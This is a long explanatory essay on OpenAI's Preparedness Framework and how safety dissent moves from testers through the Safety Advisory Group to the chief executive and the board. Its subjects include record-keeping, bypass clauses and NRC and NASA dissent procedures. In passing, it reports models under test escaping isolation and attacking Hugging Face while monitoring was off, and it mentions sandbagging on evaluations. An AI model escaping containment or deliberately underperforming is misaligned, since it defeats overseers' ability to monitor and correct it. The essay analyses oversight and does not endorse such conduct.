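# How Dissent Travels Through OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to Leadership and the Board

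## Who makes safety decisions at OpenAI, and how to judge whether dissent is heard

Since December 2023, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has had a policy called the Preparedness Framework for deciding whether a new AI model is too dangerous to release or keep developing. The current version covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Staff test the model, an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the results and recommends what to do, the chief executive decides, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the decision. People at any of these stages may disagree with a safety judgment, and what happens to their disagreement depends a good deal on who appoints whom and who can overrule whom.

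### The parties, in the order a case meets them

A case starts with the staff who test models. The first version of OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), assigned this work to the Preparedness team, which ran evaluations, forecast risks and sent a monthly report to the SAG, the leadership and the board. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), names no such team. Test results go into a Capabilities Report for the SAG, but OpenAI does not specify who writes it.

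OpenAI and the Financial Times partly disagree about who does the testing now. In August 2026 the newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) denied this, saying that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, each risk has its own person in charge. If the Financial Times is right, no team below Jain sees the evidence on all the risks together, and a tester with doubts has to start with the one leader responsible for that subject.

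OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the CEO or someone the CEO designates, appoints the members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It also appoints the SAG Chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI committed in the Beta to consult the board about these appointments, but that commitment does not appear in version 2. Neither version lists the members.

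The SAG existed before version 2, which restated the group's duties, so any claim that version 2 created it is wrong. OpenAI announced in the Beta that it was creating the group, and Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported this the next day. In February 2025, two months before version 2, OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that it had established the SAG.

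The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises OpenAI Leadership on whether to deploy a model. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, and it controls the resources for carrying out the framework, including any extra work on safeguards. A SAG member who opposes a launch is therefore disagreeing with the office that appointed them and that controls the resources for any safeguards they may want.

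The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the full board rank above the chief executive. The SSC, whose formation OpenAI announced in May 2024, is made up of board members. Under version 2, the SSC can review decisions and require reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or require a different course.

### The foundation and the company

"The board" can now mean either of two boards at OpenAI. One belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and the other to OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that the Foundation has controlled since a restructuring in October 2025. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The Foundation held only 26% of the company's shares when the restructuring closed, but it controls the company through special voting rights. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*,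 it appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, directors who deal with safety and security may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The nonprofit reviews and the company builds and sells, but nearly the same people sit on both boards. At the restructuring, every Foundation director also joined the company's board except Zico Kolter, chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), who attends the company board's meetings as a non-voting observer. Altman sits on both boards, so he belongs to the body that may reverse his own decisions.

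The two state attorneys general who reviewed the restructuring asked for somewhat more separation between the two boards. California required OpenAI to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board within a year, and Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records the same condition. In September 2026, with about a month left, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found that OpenAI had not yet named that director. OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both joined both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers. A dissent that reaches the Foundation's board therefore goes to people who, except for Kolter, also direct the business.

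Version 2 predates all of this. It refers only to OpenAI's board of directors, which in April 2025 meant the nonprofit's board. The natural reading today is that the Foundation's board has the power to reverse decisions, but OpenAI has not revised the text to make that clear.

### The governing documents

The Preparedness Framework (Beta), dated 18 December 2023, introduced OpenAI's scheme for scoring each model's risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place. The Beta is now mainly useful for comparing OpenAI's later promises with its earlier ones.

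OpenAI currently uses Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. In this version, OpenAI cut the tracked areas to three (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and replaced the four risk levels with two thresholds. It also introduced the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, on which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) bases its judgment. The rules on who decides are on one page, in Appendix B.

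OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires of OpenAI, and the public summary of the one it keeps under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It also covers disasters too small for the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

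The Frontier Governance Framework adds little for a person who disagrees. It names the legal entities responsible for compliance and gives the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversight of these risks for European purposes. For more on how OpenAI governs deployment, it refers the reader to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document watered down, partly because it does not task the SAG with judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI faces penalties in California if it fails to follow the Frontier Governance Framework, so a duty that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may not be backed by those penalties. It is unclear whether the reference to Appendix B is enough to bring those rules under the California law, and neither document addresses this.

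OpenAI plans to replace version 2. In that version, it committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year and expected to update it before any model reached the higher of the two thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. In August, evidence emerged that another model, Astra, might have reached the higher threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both developments and promises a revised framework. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September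 2026, no revision had appeared since April 2025. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists its new safety publications, so readers can check there for a replacement before relying on version 2.

### High capability, Critical capability and residual risk

Under version 2, a model has High capability if it could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm. It has Critical capability if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

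Cybersecurity gives the clearest example. A model is rated High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human guidance. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models High, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company had designated Critical.

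A dispute over a model's label can affect whether work on it stops. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and during development as well if the model is Critical. In version 2, it also committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified what safeguards at that level would be.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. If OpenAI trains a High model to refuse requests for help with attacks, monitors how customers use it, and bans those who abuse it, a few skilled attackers may still get past all three measures. The residual risk is the risk that they cause severe harm. The SAG has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for that phrase, so careful people can accept every figure in a Safeguards Report and still disagree about whether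 to launch the model.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Section 3.3 of version 2 governs disagreements about evidence, which concern what the model can do. OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The SAG then weighs the scores together with everything else it knows. A tester might object that a score came out low because the team set the model up poorly, or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The text gives this objection some support, since OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. The tester could ask for a "deep dive", a slower study that may bring in outside experts or laboratory work. But the SAG may stop at the automated tests if the scores stay below the preset level, so a tester who distrusts a reassuring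 result has to persuade the group to keep looking.

Disagreements about safeguards fall under section 4.2. Both sides may agree that the model is High but disagree about whether the protections are good enough. The Safeguards Report should assess the residual risk and list any notable limitations in the information, which gives a dissenter specific claims to dispute. The SAG also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose, and a dissenter may think that comparison is too generous. These technical questions rest on a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, which Appendix B leaves to OpenAI Leadership.

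The third kind is an allegation that OpenAI broke its own policy, such as by deploying a covered model that never went to the SAG. Under Section 5.1, any employee can report a suspected violation through the Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI's rules for staff who report misconduct or safety problems. One of the policy's channels, the Integrity Line, takes anonymous reports. OpenAI commits to tracking and appropriately investigating such reports.

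It helps a dissenter to know which kind of dispute they have, especially after losing an argument. Suppose the SAG finds the safeguards inadequate and the chief executive launches the model anyway. The stronger reading of the current text seems to be that this is allowed, because Appendix B lets the chief executive accept any residual risk. A dissenter could still call it a violation, because High models must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. If instead somebody left a bad test result out of the Capabilities Report, the dissenter has both a dispute about evidence and a possible violation, and can pursue both.

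Some objections fit none of these routes well. On 27 June 2026, by Not For Private Gain's account, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a running evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not have to be stopped. The activity was part of the sequence that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. A colleague who wanted to stop the evaluation would have been objecting to how OpenAI was running a test. Version 2 ties the SAG's review mainly to deployments, so there is no obvious report in which to record such an objection. The nearest route is again section 5.1, which also covers concerns about how OpenAI implements the policy.

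### Four tests for whether a dissent is heard

Four questions apply at every stage, from testers to the board. Each needs two answers, one for the written rule and one for what people did, because staff may ignore a rule, and an unwritten good practice can end when the person who kept it leaves.

1. Is the dissent written down with its reasons? A note that the SAG recommended deployment fails this test if two members objected and the note omits them. So does a bare count of votes. A later reader needs the reasons in order to check whether the dissenters turned out to be right.

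2. Does it reach the next decision-maker unfiltered? The dissenter's own words should travel upward, or at least a summary that the dissenter has approved. A summary by someone who won the argument is a poor substitute, however honest, since that person has already judged the objection to be weak.

3. Must someone answer it? An answer here means a reply with reasons, from a person who has the authority to change the decision, early enough for it to change. An acknowledgement of receipt is something less. So is a promise to investigate, which may leave the person who raised the matter with no reply at all.

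4. Is the dissenter protected? Dismissal is the obvious threat, but there are quieter ones, such as a transfer to other work or the loss of a seat on the SAG. Members serve for a year at a time, and version 2 puts no conditions on a refusal to reappoint them. Leadership could drop a persistent objector simply by letting the term run out, and the objector would find it very hard to prove why.

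## What the Safety Advisory Group writes down when its members disagree

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can disagree about whether a model needs their review, whether it has reached a dangerous level of capability, and whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI has promised to record the group's decision and its reasoning, but has made no public promise to record who disagreed or why.

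### From test results to a recommendation

The SAG may first have to settle whether a model needs review at all. Under version 2, OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. This includes every frontier model meant for outside release, internal agents that are much more capable than earlier ones, and existing models whose conditions of use change a lot, for instance because customers can now fine-tune them. Compressed or fine-tuned versions of a model below the High threshold usually need nothing further. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final determination, so a disagreement over coverage can be settled before any report reaches the group.

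Because of the exception for risks that an earlier report addresses, later launches can rely on the first report on a new danger for a long time. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse safeguards that are already in place. Suppose three members doubted a monitoring system when the group first reviewed it, and nobody recorded their doubts. Later models could then launch with the same system without a fresh review, and the people launching them would have no way to learn that the first review was close.

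For a covered model, staff compile the automated test results into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how the SAG interprets them. This report replaced the Beta's Scorecard, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend that staff implement and assess safeguards. If the scores stayed below the preset level, it can find that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. It can also request a deep dive, which is a slower study.

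A model might score above the preset level on a test that some members consider too easy. OpenAI lists no finding of "not crossed" for that situation, but the list is not exhaustive and the SAG is supposed to use holistic judgment, so the group could probably still reach that finding. The more cautious members would have the stronger argument, because OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A member arguing for caution can cite that practice and needs to show only that doubt remains.

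Once a model has crossed, the SAG turns to the Safeguards Report. Staff list the ways in which severe harm could happen, match each one to the safeguards meant to prevent it, and give details of how well those safeguards work. The SAG reads this alongside the Capabilities Report and the threat model, which is OpenAI's written account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It can then reach one of three findings:

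1. The SAG is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and it recommends deployment.
2. The SAG asks for further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
3. The SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, and it recommends different deployment conditions or stronger safeguards.

Even with the third finding, the SAG is supposed to suggest changes that would make the deployment acceptable, and to keep them as targeted and non-disruptive as it can. The Beta (OpenAI, 2023) stated the same preference but added that pausing deployment or development might be necessary as a last resort. OpenAI left that sentence out of version 2. A member who believes that no available safeguard would be enough therefore has no finding that quite fits, and would have to argue for the third one without naming a remedy.

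All of these findings go to OpenAI Leadership as recommendations, and leadership can also act without the SAG. The group settles only a few matters itself. It decides unclear questions of coverage, approves the threat models, chooses when to request a deep dive on a model that may be nearing the Critical threshold, and may seek an independent expert's opinion on the evidence. Approving threat models matters because OpenAI bases its capability thresholds on them. If a threat model leaves out a route to harm, an AI model that opens that route may never cross a threshold, and members who raised that route earlier will find nothing in the later reports to attach their objection to.

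### Who sits on the group

OpenAI has published no minimum or maximum size for the SAG, no quorum and no voting rule. The members are supposed to provide "a diversity of perspectives", but OpenAI does not say which teams or specialties must have a seat. The SAG Chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", which could mean that the Chair breaks ties, or that the Chair listens to everyone and then decides alone. Under the second reading, the Chair could overrule a majority of members.

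Because OpenAI Leadership appoints both the members and the Chair, the Beta's promise to consult the board about appointments had some value to a dissenter. The promise was modest, since OpenAI described such consultation as common for important roles and it gave the board no veto. But it gave directors a regular occasion to ask why someone was leaving the group. Under version 2, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand that information, but a member would have to think to ask.

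Sandhini Agarwal appears to be the last SAG chair OpenAI has named publicly. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, reports that a company spokesperson identified Agarwal in April 2025. By then Agarwal had worked at OpenAI for five years and had led the SAG for about two months. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had consolidated all safety governance under the SAG. Agarwal was heading that work, including "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary. If that description was accurate, a member who thought the safeguards were too weak would have been challenging the Chair's own work with the Chair present.

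The spokesperson also said the SAG's leadership rotates on one-year terms. If that applied to Agarwal, the term ended around February 2026 unless leadership renewed it. Version 2 sets no term for the Chair, whose role is only "expected to rotate".

Much of OpenAI's safety leadership has changed since then. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in July 2026 and Saachi Jain replaced him, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. All three have been safety leaders, so any of them may have sat on the SAG, but OpenAI has not confirmed this, and TNW did not name a current chair. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the people who approved a safeguard in 2025 were still there to explain it a year later.

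### What OpenAI promises to document

In the Beta, OpenAI promised to document the framework, the reports and the decisions, and to make them visible to the board and within the company, with redactions where it restricted research to certain teams. The SAG Chair would send each case to leadership with a draft of possible next steps and the rationale for them, and would share it with the board and the Preparedness team. A later passage about audits and safety drills says the Chair "synthesizes final recommendation", but OpenAI did not say whether that synthesis should include disagreements or smooth them over.

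In version 2, OpenAI promises to document "relevant reports made to the SAG" and the SAG's "decision and reasoning". Employees may request and receive a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, with limits for highly sensitive information.

Version 2 improves on the Beta by adding a promise to document the SAG's reasoning, since the Beta's clause on internal visibility covered only reports and decisions. But fewer people can read the result. Under the Beta, staff could in principle read the reports and decisions themselves. Now they have to know that a decision exists, ask about it, and accept a summary of the test findings and the SAG's recommendation. OpenAI has not promised to include the reasoning in that summary. It also sets no deadline for answering a request, does not say who writes the summary, and offers no appeal against a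 refusal.

It is also unclear how much of the SAG's work the promise covers. OpenAI uses the singular "decision" right after mentioning the reports made to the group, so the word most naturally means the SAG's decision on those reports. The promise might then not cover a ruling that a model needs no review, which may come before any report exists, or the approval of a threat model. Someone at OpenAI who read the promise broadly would document those as well.

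OpenAI has required a written opposing case in only one situation. Under the Beta, a team that wanted to change the framework itself had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for the change "and evidence against". This requirement did not cover decisions about particular models. It also had the team proposing the change write the case against it, which is weaker than letting an opponent write it. In version 2, the SAG still reviews proposed changes, but teams no longer have to include contrary evidence.

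Version 2 gives outside experts a firmer place in the record than the SAG's own members. If the SAG asks for an independent expert opinion and receives one, such as a university virologist's view that the safeguards are inadequate, OpenAI commits to including it in the analysis presented to the group. No rule requires anyone to write down the same objection when a SAG member raises it in a meeting.

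### What the silence proves

Neither version of OpenAI's governance rules requires anyone to record a minority view, so a Chair who leaves one out breaks no published rule. A member whose objection was left out could complain that OpenAI had failed to document the group's reasoning, but the company could answer that it had promised only to document the reasons for the decision, and had done so.

The silence is much weaker evidence about what happens in the SAG's meetings. OpenAI may have an internal charter or a template for minutes that covers disagreement. A careful Chair may routinely attach every objection. The SAG may also rarely split, because the second finding gives members who disagree about the evidence an easy compromise, which is to ask for more of it. A public policy document would not show any of this, and leaving it out is not evidence of bad faith.

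There is little evidence about what happens in practice. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had followed through, or who was working on it. This account is anonymous, predates version 2, and concerns safety work in general, but it suggests that the visibility promised in the Beta had not reached everyone. OpenAI's public statements add little. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, it wrote that the evidence had "led us to conclude" this, without mentioning the SAG or any difference of opinion.

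If recording dissent were only an unwritten habit and a new Chair dropped it, members would also have no written rule to cite.

### Seven members, split four to three

The wording leaves a lot open. Suppose OpenAI has a model with High biological capability, which is the ability to meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create known biological threats. All seven members of an imaginary SAG agree on that rating but disagree about the safeguards, which are training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users, and banning those who misuse it.

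The Safeguards Report states that expert testers spent 300 hours trying to get dangerous help and succeeded four times. The monitoring system caught three of the four. Four members think the safeguards are good enough, because a novice would be less skilled than the testers and would probably lose the account before getting far. Three disagree, pointing out that one success raised no alert and that real attackers could spend months on the problem. They add that nobody has measured how easily a banned user can open a new account, even though OpenAI lists that among the possible tests of a safeguard. They would support a launch to vetted laboratories but not to the public.

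The outcome depends on the Chair. If the Chair is among the four, the SAG will probably recommend deployment. If the Chair is among the three, the Chair may be able to use the power to make final decisions to find the safeguards insufficient, and the four would then hold the minority view even though they outnumber the other side. The Chair could also ask for a test of how easily banned users return, which might satisfy everyone.

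The Chair should hesitate over the word "confident" in the first finding, because it is hard to call a group confident when three of its seven members are not. A strict reader would say that a four-to-three split calls for more evaluation, but OpenAI does not define the word or say how many members must have doubts before the group no longer counts as confident. OpenAI does have a rule for unresolved doubt elsewhere in its safety work. When its new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The SAG has no published rule of this kind.

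In this example, the Chair sides with the four and the SAG recommends deployment. Under the Beta, the members would have argued over whether the model's risk after safeguards scored medium, which allowed deployment, or high, which did not. The table compares the written records that OpenAI's rules would have produced.

| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Scorecard and the Preparedness team's report | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report |
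| The SAG's position | The Chair's case to leadership, with draft next steps and rationale | The SAG's decision, reasoning and recommendation |
| The four-to-three count | No requirement | No requirement |
| The three members' reasons | No requirement | No requirement, though some may appear among the report's limitations |
| What other employees can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary of the test results and recommendation, on request |

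Under version 2, the Chair could meet the promise to document the SAG's decision and reasoning with a record like this:

> The SAG is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk and recommends deployment. Expert testers rarely got past the refusals, and monitoring caught most of the cases in which they did.

The Chair could also write this:

> Four members find the safeguards sufficient and three do not. The three note that one successful attempt raised no alert and that nobody has measured how easily a banned user can return. They would support release to vetted laboratories only. The SAG recommends deployment.

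Both records comply with the published text. A chief executive who reads the first can infer from "most" that monitoring missed something, but would have to go back to the Safeguards Report to find out what. The second gives two specific weaknesses and a less drastic alternative to cancelling the launch. An employee who asks for a summary may get the same test results and SAG recommendation to deploy in either case.

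The difference between the two records would matter most if a safeguard failed. Suppose that six months later a banned user returns under a new name and gets help with a pathogen. OpenAI has committed to reviewing its safeguards when it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Reviewers with the second record would see that three members had predicted the failure, and could ask why nobody ran the test. If they had only the first record, they would have to rely on the memories of people whose terms may have ended.

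### One recommendation or a written minority view

There are arguments for sending leadership a single recommendation. A chief executive deciding on a launch needs an answer, and one opinion that the group has argued through may be more useful than seven separate ones. Members may also speak more freely if they know nobody will quote them later. In a company that faces lawsuits and regulators, a written dissent can become evidence, so some people would say less and others would write objections mainly to protect themselves.

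A minority report can also help the side that wants to launch. If five of seven members find the safeguards insufficient and the other two write down their reasons for launching, the chief executive receives a written case for overruling the majority. Written dissent passes on more information about the disagreement, which may support launching or delaying, so it will not necessarily slow dangerous launches, even though some people favour it for that reason.

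Even so, the case for recording the minority view seems considerably stronger. OpenAI Leadership accepts the residual risk, and it can hardly do so knowingly if it has not heard how large some of its advisers think the risk is. Suppose, in the invented case, that the four members in the majority each put the chance of a serious failure within a year at 1%, and the three in the minority each put it at 20%. The average is about 9%, but if the recommendation reflects only the majority's view, leadership will see a figure near 1%. The average may not be right either, and the three could simply be wrong. Still, a chief executive who sees only the 1% will not know there is a disagreement to ask about.

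Writing down a minority view need not take long. It could be a paragraph, as in the second record above. OpenAI has a fast track for urgent risks, where waiting for a written objection might be dangerous, but members could state their disagreement aloud and write it down afterwards. The fear of lawsuits is harder to answer, but it applies just as much to the Safeguards Report, in which OpenAI already asks for notable limitations.

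Two US agencies with long experience of catastrophic risk put such disagreements in writing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, describes one of its procedures in a 2014 management directive, *NRC Non-Concurrence Process*. An employee who disagrees with a document awaiting approval can file an objection on a standard form. The manager responsible for the document must respond, and the official who signs it must first consider both the objection and the response. The form then becomes part of the agency's records.

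NASA's *Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements* goes further by having the two sides of a formal dissent write up the issue together, including the facts they agree on, their positions and what each side recommends. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice. The dissenter gets the decision in writing and can appeal upward, as far as the agency's Administrator. In an emergency, the two sides can make their case orally and write it up later.

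In both agencies, management can still overrule the dissenter. Both are also public bodies with legal duties that OpenAI does not have, so OpenAI could not adopt their rules unchanged. NASA's joint statement would be the most useful part to copy, because it prevents either side from summarizing the other's argument unfairly. In the four-to-three case, the majority would have to write down why the missing test on banned users did not matter.

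OpenAI has since moved in this direction for a different kind of decision, whether to continue a training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, contains its early guidelines for reviewing these runs. OpenAI wants staff to prepare structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence, as is common in other safety-critical industries.

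In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜 says that someone other than the writer of the safety case must then produce an objection report. That person looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them.

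These rules address some of the arguments against written dissent. Since every safety case gets an objection report, writing one does not make anyone look like a troublemaker, and the team has to reply. But the writer is assigned to find fault and may not believe the objections. The three members in the invented case do believe theirs, and a reader would reasonably give their objections more weight. The guidelines cover training runs and do not change how the SAG records a disagreement about whether to deploy a finished model.

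Until OpenAI replaces version 2, a SAG member in the minority has to rely on the existing text. Before the group votes, the member can ask the writers of the Safeguards Report to list the objection among its notable limitations. The SAG's advice to leadership has to cover "any applicable risks" as well as next steps, which gives the member grounds for asking the Chair to mention the risk that worries the minority. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also has to document why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, it would no longer hold if banned users turned out to return easily.

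The best option for a member who disagrees may be to write the objection as a short memo and send it to the whole group before the decision. OpenAI has promised to document relevant reports made to the SAG, and the clause does not limit these to reports by testing staff. The Chair could still decide that a member's memo does not count as a report, but every other member would already have received it.

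## How the chief executive can accept, reject or bypass the recommendation

OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, can approve or reject a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), or decide before the group has made one. Both versions of the Preparedness Framework allow this, and neither requires leadership to explain its decision to the group.

### Approving, rejecting and accepting the risk

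Even if leadership agrees to the SAG's request for stronger safeguards, building them takes money and staff that leadership controls. Under the Beta, leadership also oversaw the safeguards, and the SAG helped only if leadership asked. Version 2 gives the SAG a stronger role because it now oversees how staff implement the framework, so a member who argued for a safeguard can later ask whether anyone built it.

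The chief executive can hold back a model that the SAG cleared or launch one that it opposed. A chief executive who launches against the SAG's advice might consider the safeguards good enough, or might agree that they fall short but accept the residual risk. Dissenters have some grounds for calling the launch a violation in the second case, but hardly any in the first. This gives a chief executive who wants to overrule the group a reason to present the decision as a disagreement about the safeguards.

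The Beta's rule against deploying models that scored above medium was less strict than it looks, because leadership was the "default decision-maker on all decisions", including changes to the Scorecard that held the scores. A chief executive could have lowered a score from high to medium against the SAG's advice and stayed within the limit. Colleagues could at least have noticed the changed score. When leadership accepts a residual risk under version 2, there may be no such trace.

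The chief executive can also hand the decision to someone else. In March 2026, *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* (Palazzolo and Efrati) reported that Sam Altman had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on supply chains, data centers and raising capital. The report concerns who manages those teams, and Altman may well have kept the launch decisions. OpenAI has not promised to announce when someone else is making them, and it does not rule anyone out, so that person could be the executive whose product is waiting to launch. Dissenters would benefit from finding out early who is deciding.

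### The "filibuster" clause

In both versions of the framework, OpenAI states that leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation and that the SAG therefore cannot "filibuster", the US Senate term for a minority holding up a vote by prolonging debate. The wording barely changed between versions, but OpenAI moved the statement. In the Beta, it came directly after the board's power to reverse decisions, as a note on how leadership decides. In version 2, it comes at the end of the list of the SAG's responsibilities, where it fits oddly.

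The word "filibuster" suggests a narrow purpose, which is to let leadership decide if the SAG keeps asking for more tests. The rest of the sentence is broader, since a decision made "without the SAG's participation" could be one that leadership never referred to the group. OpenAI has not said which reading it intends, and a chief executive could defend either.

Even on the broad reading, the clause does not waive the automated tests or the Capabilities Report, which section 3.3 of version 2 requires for every covered model. Leadership could probably launch a model before the SAG finished its review without breaking the rules, but OpenAI would violate section 3.3 if staff never sent the SAG a Capabilities Report, and any employee could report that violation. SAG members who hear of a launch they did not review should first check whether they received one.

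If a bypass means that the SAG makes no decision, OpenAI also has no SAG reasoning to document, and an employee who asks for a summary would get test results without a recommendation. This is worse for dissenters than losing the argument, because someone who loses can at least point to the advice that leadership received.

### The fast track for urgent risks

OpenAI has a separate procedure for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly, such as when staff discover that a model is less safe than they thought. The SAG can process the report urgently while its Chair coordinates with leadership on any immediate response. Under the Beta, the Preparedness team could request urgent processing. The wording in Version 2 is only "we can request", which might mean any employee or only the people who run the process. Neither version sets a deadline or names anyone who must grant the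 request.

The fast track speeds up the SAG's review of a danger, whereas the filibuster clause lets leadership proceed without a review. The two can work together in an emergency. If a model starts attacking outside systems on a Sunday night, the chief executive should be able to shut it down without waiting for the SAG, which can review the case on Monday. But the fast track also weakens the case for bypassing the SAG to launch a model, because if the group can review a danger urgently, leadership could also ask it for a quick answer before a launch.

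In the Beta, OpenAI planned for the SAG to call safety drills at least once a year to rehearse emergencies. One purpose was to see how decisions held up under pressure from the business and the company's culture. In version 2, OpenAI gave these drills lower priority in favour of continuous testing of its safeguards, which would not show whether a chief executive listens to bad news shortly before a launch.

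### What leadership does not have to do

No rule requires the chief executive to reply in writing when rejecting the SAG's advice. In section 5.1, OpenAI promises to document the SAG's reasoning, but not leadership's. Two other commitments come closer to requiring a written reply. In section 5.2, OpenAI promises to publish its "reasoning for the deployment decision" for major deployments, though it may summarize or redact this. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the SAG's recommendations are supposed to inform OpenAI's written justification for accepting a model's risks, where "available and appropriate".

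So leadership does sometimes have to explain a launch. But both commitments concern the reasons for launching, and OpenAI could meet them without mentioning that the SAG had advised against launching. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote only that "we believe" Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so a reader cannot tell whether leadership followed the group's advice.

A rejected recommendation does not return to the SAG for a reply, and the board's committee may review the case but does not have to. Since the Chair does not have to report a split, leadership may not know that anyone disagreed. Nothing in the framework prevents the chief executive from asking how many members objected or calling each of them, which would take little time.

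### Should one person decide?

Critics sometimes underrate the arguments for a single decision-maker. A group that could insist on every request for further evaluation could block a launch for months without having to say that the model was unsafe. Delaying a model that finds security flaws also delays the help it gives defenders in fixing them, and specialists who expect blame for an accident but no credit for a useful product may lean towards waiting. Giving the chief executive the final decision also makes one person clearly responsible for it, whereas if six people must sign, each may assume that one of the others checked the difficult part.

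That last argument works only if others can find out who decided and what advice they had. The published rules guarantee neither, so OpenAI has concentrated the power to decide without doing much to hold the decision-maker accountable.

The first argument against this arrangement is that the chief executive, who appoints the SAG's members, also has to bring in money. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described a change of top executives as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. A chief executive preparing for a share sale has a reason to dislike delays. That is a reason for somebody outside the chain of command to see the SAG's advice, though it does not show that commercial pressure changed any safety decision.

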